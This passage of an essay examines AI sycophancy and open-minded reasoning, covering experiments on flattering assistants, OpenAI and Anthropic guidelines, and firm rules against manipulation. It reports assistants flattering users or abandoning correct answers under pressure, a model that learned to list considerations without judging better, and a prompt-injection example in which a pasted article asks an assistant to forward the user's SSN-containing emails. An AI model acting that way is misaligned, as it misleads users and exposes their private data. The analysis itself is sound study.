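People who used the ordinary assistant ended up more confident than they began, although 94% of them were wrong. Those who saw random sets lost most of their confidence, which was appropriate because most of them hadn't found the rule either. More people dropped out of the random-set group, but its success rate would still be about 25% if every dropout were counted as a failure.

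Ignoring people's guesses worked about twice as well as contradicting them. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up by two". An assistant trying to contradict this guess might offer 2, 8, 14, which still fits "even numbers going up". A random set such as 30, 4, 18 rules out both. Contradicting users is therefore a poor substitute for being fair, because their guesses still determine what evidence they see.

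Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that a sycophantic assistant can mislead people who reason perfectly well. Suppose that 100 people each think it 60% likely that a herbal tea helps with sleep. Sixty of them tell an assistant that it does and 40 that it doesn't, and each asks for a typical review. If the tea works, 80% of reviews are good, and if it doesn't, 20% are. A sycophantic assistant picks each review as if the user were right, so 56 people see a good review and 44 see a bad one. Each person wrongly assumes that the review is typical but otherwise reasons correctly, so by Bayes' rule a good review raises their confidence to 86% and a bad one lowers it to 27%. Average confidence stays at 60%, whether or not the tea works. If the tea didn't work and the assistant picked reviews at random, the average would fall to 39%. With enough reviews from the sycophantic assistant,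 about 60 people would become almost certain that the tea works and 40 almost certain that it doesn't.

The number game is abstract, and the answer had no consequences. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied more realistic choices and got a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their choice, either after chatting with an ordinary assistant or a more sycophantic one, or without chatting to an assistant.

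The ordinary assistant flattered people and gave them 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the assistant would push people further apart.

The two results are compatible if people benefit from seeing even some evidence against their idea. An assistant that gives 63% more arguments for one side than the other still gives nearly two-fifths of its arguments for the other side. People tend to think of their own side's arguments first, as Perkins's students did, so the opposing ones may have been more useful to them. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the assistant more one-sided, people's choices were no longer more moderate, on average, than those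 of people who hadn't used an assistant. A fairer assistant than the ordinary one might have helped more, but Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test one.

Personal conflicts may be riskier. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. Sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than non-sycophantic replies did. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison doesn't show how people would have felt without any AI. The non-sycophantic assistant may have talked some people into apologising.

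The choice of comparison also matters for political opinions. According to Batista and Griffiths, Steve Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that brief chats with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, but Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in the same research had no such effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presents several perspectives and, in two of its studies, also with a challenging one.

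All this concerns what people conclude, not whether they become better thinkers. A Templeton Foundation project is testing whether people become more open-minded after an AI gives them strong arguments against a mistaken belief.

### Clues about whom to trust

Someone who can't check an answer has to judge its source. Baron and High suggest that people can do this by looking for signs that the source has considered other possibilities. In one study, they showed 100 adults eight pairs of opinions that differed in whether the speaker conceded any point to the other side. One speaker called Obamacare devastating and saw no good reason to keep it. Another acknowledged that it had helped some people but still wanted to repeal it.

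People who scored higher on AOT had a stronger preference for speakers who made such concessions. The correlation was 0.36 for trust and 0.37 for how fairly the speaker seemed to have thought. Democrats scored higher on AOT than Republicans but weren't clearly more sensitive to the concessions, so party differences probably don't fully explain the result.

An assistant could give its users clues like these by naming the best evidence against its answer. This would help them decide when to look further, provided the assistant had really weighed that evidence.

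### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

Both companies' published guidelines for how their models should behave include much of what AOT requires. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) says that an assistant should answer factual questions from reliable evidence, and that the facts it gives should not depend on how the user words the question or what the user thinks. When people ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should act like a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

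OpenAI also ranks answers by correctness and confidence. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI says assistants should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. For example, if someone gets dizzy on standing up, the assistant should name the likely cause, a drop in blood pressure, and say that there are other possibilities. OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

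In its current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to follow the evidence where it leads, to examine convenient conclusions at least as carefully as inconvenient ones, and to avoid flattery. The second request is close to Baron's standard of fairness.

The models don't always meet these goals. OpenAI says so, and *SpecEval* (2025) gives the flattering GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy is also only a default, so a user or a developer building on the model can explicitly switch it off.

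### Settled questions and arguments nobody can refute

In Baron's theory, confidence should follow the evidence, so an open-minded assistant should not treat every question as open or give the case for a flat Earth as much space as the case against it. OpenAI likewise wants assistants to give views attention in proportion to their support, and warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view.

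Moral and political questions are harder. OpenAI wants its assistant to describe the main positions on a question like euthanasia without taking a side, except on matters such as genocide and slavery. Its stated reason is that an assistant should help humanity and not shape it. This neutrality is compatible with AOT, which sets standards for thinking and doesn't require anyone to state a conclusion. But the assistant shouldn't extend its neutrality about a policy to the relevant facts. In OpenAI's model answer on taxing the wealthy, the assistant says that higher taxes could raise significant revenue and could also drive capital abroad. The assistant could add how large economists think each effect is, and how sure they are, without saying whether to raise the tax.

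Jeremy Fantl makes a deeper objection in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that if you know something is true, you can also know that an argument against it is misleading, even if every step looks right to you. You can then dismiss the argument, he says, without becoming less confident in your belief. For example, Zeno argued that a runner can never overtake a tortoise, and people were right to go on believing that runners do, long before mathematicians could say what was wrong with his argument.

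In practice, the advice from AOT is often nearly the same. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure of a claim when a user presents an argument against it that the assistant can't fault. Suppose also that such arguments turn up against 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones, because clever people enjoy inventing them. The odds on the claim should fall from 99:1 to 33:1, or about 97%. If the assistant had been only 60% sure, the same argument should lower its confidence to 33% and change its answer.

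Fantl's view would have helped the models that stopped saying the Earth is round because they couldn't answer a sceptic. It works less well as a general rule for assistants, because a model can be certain of something it doesn't know. GPT-5.1 nearly always kept a conclusion after reading a fact that defeated it, and letting it dismiss arguments it can't answer would make that worse. An assistant should therefore dismiss such arguments only when the claim they challenge has overwhelming independent support.

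### Time, and users who just want help

Checking for mistakes takes time, and most requests are trivial. AOT allows for this, since search should stop when it is no longer worth the effort. OpenAI also tells assistants to weigh the harm a mistake could do against the user's time, and often to state an assumption instead of asking a question.

Users notice immediately when an assistant takes longer to reply, but they may never notice that the extra thinking prevented a mistake. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time in two ChatGPT settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. That is a good reason if the extra thinking rarely changed the answer. But someone who quickly gets a wrong visa deadline will still rate the reply as fast and helpful, so ratings taken straight after a reply are a poor guide to how much checking is worthwhile.

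Users may also dislike an assistant that challenges them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Two others were told to be sycophantic, to different degrees, and the fourth, the baseline, had no special instructions. When a simulated user pressed them to accept wrong answers, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

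Real people then used these versions. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. In another, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

These ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures come from a separate test. The policy questions had no agreed answer, and the final emails were about equally good with every version, so people experienced the objective version's firmness without any obvious benefit. Its instructions also affected what it said and how it said it, so people may have disliked only its manner. A better test would give people the same criticism in a warm and a cool tone.

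More sycophancy doesn't seem to please people either. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and the sycophantic ones, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment people found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable. Together, these studies suggest that companies have little commercial reason to make assistants more flattering, but may lose business if they make them much firmer.

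An assistant can be open-minded without arguing with the user, because much of the thinking happens before it replies. Someone who asks for help with a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones doesn't need a debate about whether to complain, but would want to know that the deadline for returns is tomorrow. For such cases, OpenAI advises mentioning a concern briefly and then respecting the user's decision.

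### Manipulation and firm commitments

An assistant that takes arguments seriously will meet people who use them to manipulate it. In theory, actively open-minded thinking protects against this, because it gives no extra weight to length, repetition or a confident tone. Actual models are swayed by all three, so they need other protection as well.

Part of the solution is to separate evidence from instructions, so that the assistant can learn from a source without obeying it. Under the Model Spec, instructions in a web page or a quoted document have no authority by default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the results to a stranger. The assistant can summarise the advice on meetings and ask the user about the suspicious request without acting on it.

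That doesn't help when the user makes the argument directly. For a few kinds of request, developers therefore want the answer to stay the same whatever anyone says. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic calls such rules hard constraints. Claude may grant that an argument for crossing one is interesting, and even plausible, but should still decline.

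OpenAI is stricter about discussion. It says its assistant should generally refuse to argue about how its highest-level rules apply to what it is doing, whether the user's argument is moral or logical. In one example, a user wants help writing erotica, which OpenAI's policy prohibited at the time. In the approved reply, the assistant explains the policy and adds that OpenAI has considered changing it. In the unacceptable one, it decides that the user has made a good case and agrees to help.

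These commitments need not be closed-minded, because a commitment about how to act can leave beliefs free to change. A pharmacist may believe a stranger's story about a lost prescription and still refuse to hand over morphine, because a pharmacy that relied on such stories would soon attract convincing liars. The commitments would be closed-minded if they were beliefs. For example, an assistant that refused to consider evidence that a drug was dangerous would clearly fail Baron's standards.

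The signal detection model gives a more exact version of this reasoning. The formula for the best threshold assumed that wrongly giving way and wrongly refusing are equally bad. If giving way to a bad argument does *L* times as much harm as rejecting a good one, and *p* is the share of arguments that are good, the best threshold is

*c* = ln(*L* × (1 − *p*) / *p*) / *d′*

Suppose that 1% of the arguments for helping with a dangerous pathogen are good, that a wrong "yes" is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong "no", and that the model has a *d′* of 1.5, about what GPT-6 Luna achieved on ordinary questions. The threshold is then about 7.7, and the model would accept fewer than one in 100 billion good arguments. That exact figure can't be trusted, because it comes from the far tail of a bell curve, but in practice the best policy is never to be persuaded. A thinker who weighed both kinds of error fairly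 in advance could therefore choose a rule against weighing arguments case by case.

Assistants have more reason than people to adopt such rules. A manipulator can start a new conversation after each failure, and the assistant may not remember the earlier attempts. If a model gives way to one bad argument in 1,000, someone who tries 1,000 different arguments has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Someone who fools one pharmacist may not fool the next, but all copies of a model share the same weakness, so an argument that works once may work for everyone who reads about it.

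Firm rules also have drawbacks. Anthropic says they make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. A vaccine researcher with a legitimate reason for a prohibited request will get the same refusal as a terrorist. This is tolerable if there are few such rules, they cover only severe harms, and the people who write them remain open to changing them. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026, so an objection could still lead it to change a rule even when the assistant has to follow that rule in the conversation.

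The calculation supports firm rules only where the harms are this unequal. For a question about grammar or history, *L* is close to 1, and an assistant that refused to reconsider would be stubborn. Training a model to follow a firm rule could also teach it to judge every argument against the rule as weak. An open-minded model should be able to recognize that an argument is strong and still refuse to act on it. Researchers could test this by asking the model to rate such arguments when nobody is asking it to act on them.

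### Having the disposition and displaying it

Concessions made speakers seem trustworthy to Baron and High's participants, but a language model can produce concessions without having considered anything. People who value open-mindedness most would be the most impressed. For them, an assistant that only sounds open-minded could be worse than a blunt one, because it would gain trust it didn't deserve.

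An AI assistant can be honest without being open-minded. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from Anthropic's AI safety fellowship, illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot from 1543. A user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The chatbot concludes that he is wrong because the Pope disagrees with him. It reports this conclusion honestly, but it hasn't considered whether astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope's opinion. A test for sycophancy could miss this failure because the chatbot isn't trying to please the user.

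The same post describes several habits that can make poor thinking look careful, such as burying a basic confusion in technical detail or making statements too vague to refute. It also reports an experiment that rewarded a model for mentioning considerations that people had raised about a question. The trained model reasoned at much greater length and improved on some other measures, but it seemed mainly to get better at listing considerations, and its judgment did not obviously improve. About half the time, training on one measure of truth-seeking did not improve performance on another, or made it worse. A model that has learned one sign of open-mindedness may therefore lack the others.

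Conversely, Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant was flattering and agreeable, yet it gave people enough useful information to improve their decisions. A warm manner is compatible with good thinking as long as the assistant doesn't leave out unwelcome evidence.

Ideally an assistant would be actively open-minded and also display this accurately, with warnings more common on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose an assistant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and adds a warning to 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. An answer with a warning is then wrong 47% of the time, and an answer without one only 2% of the time, so users know which answers to check. If the assistant instead adds a warning to 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, it will sound very humble, but answers with and without warnings will both be wrong 10% of the time, so the warnings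 won't help users decide which to check.

Likewise, an assistant that says "good point" equally often to sound and unsound objections is only being polite. The phrase is informative if the assistant says it mostly about objections that should change its confidence, and then changes its confidence. A user can't tell whether an assistant does this from one conversation, but a developer could measure it over thousands and publish the results.
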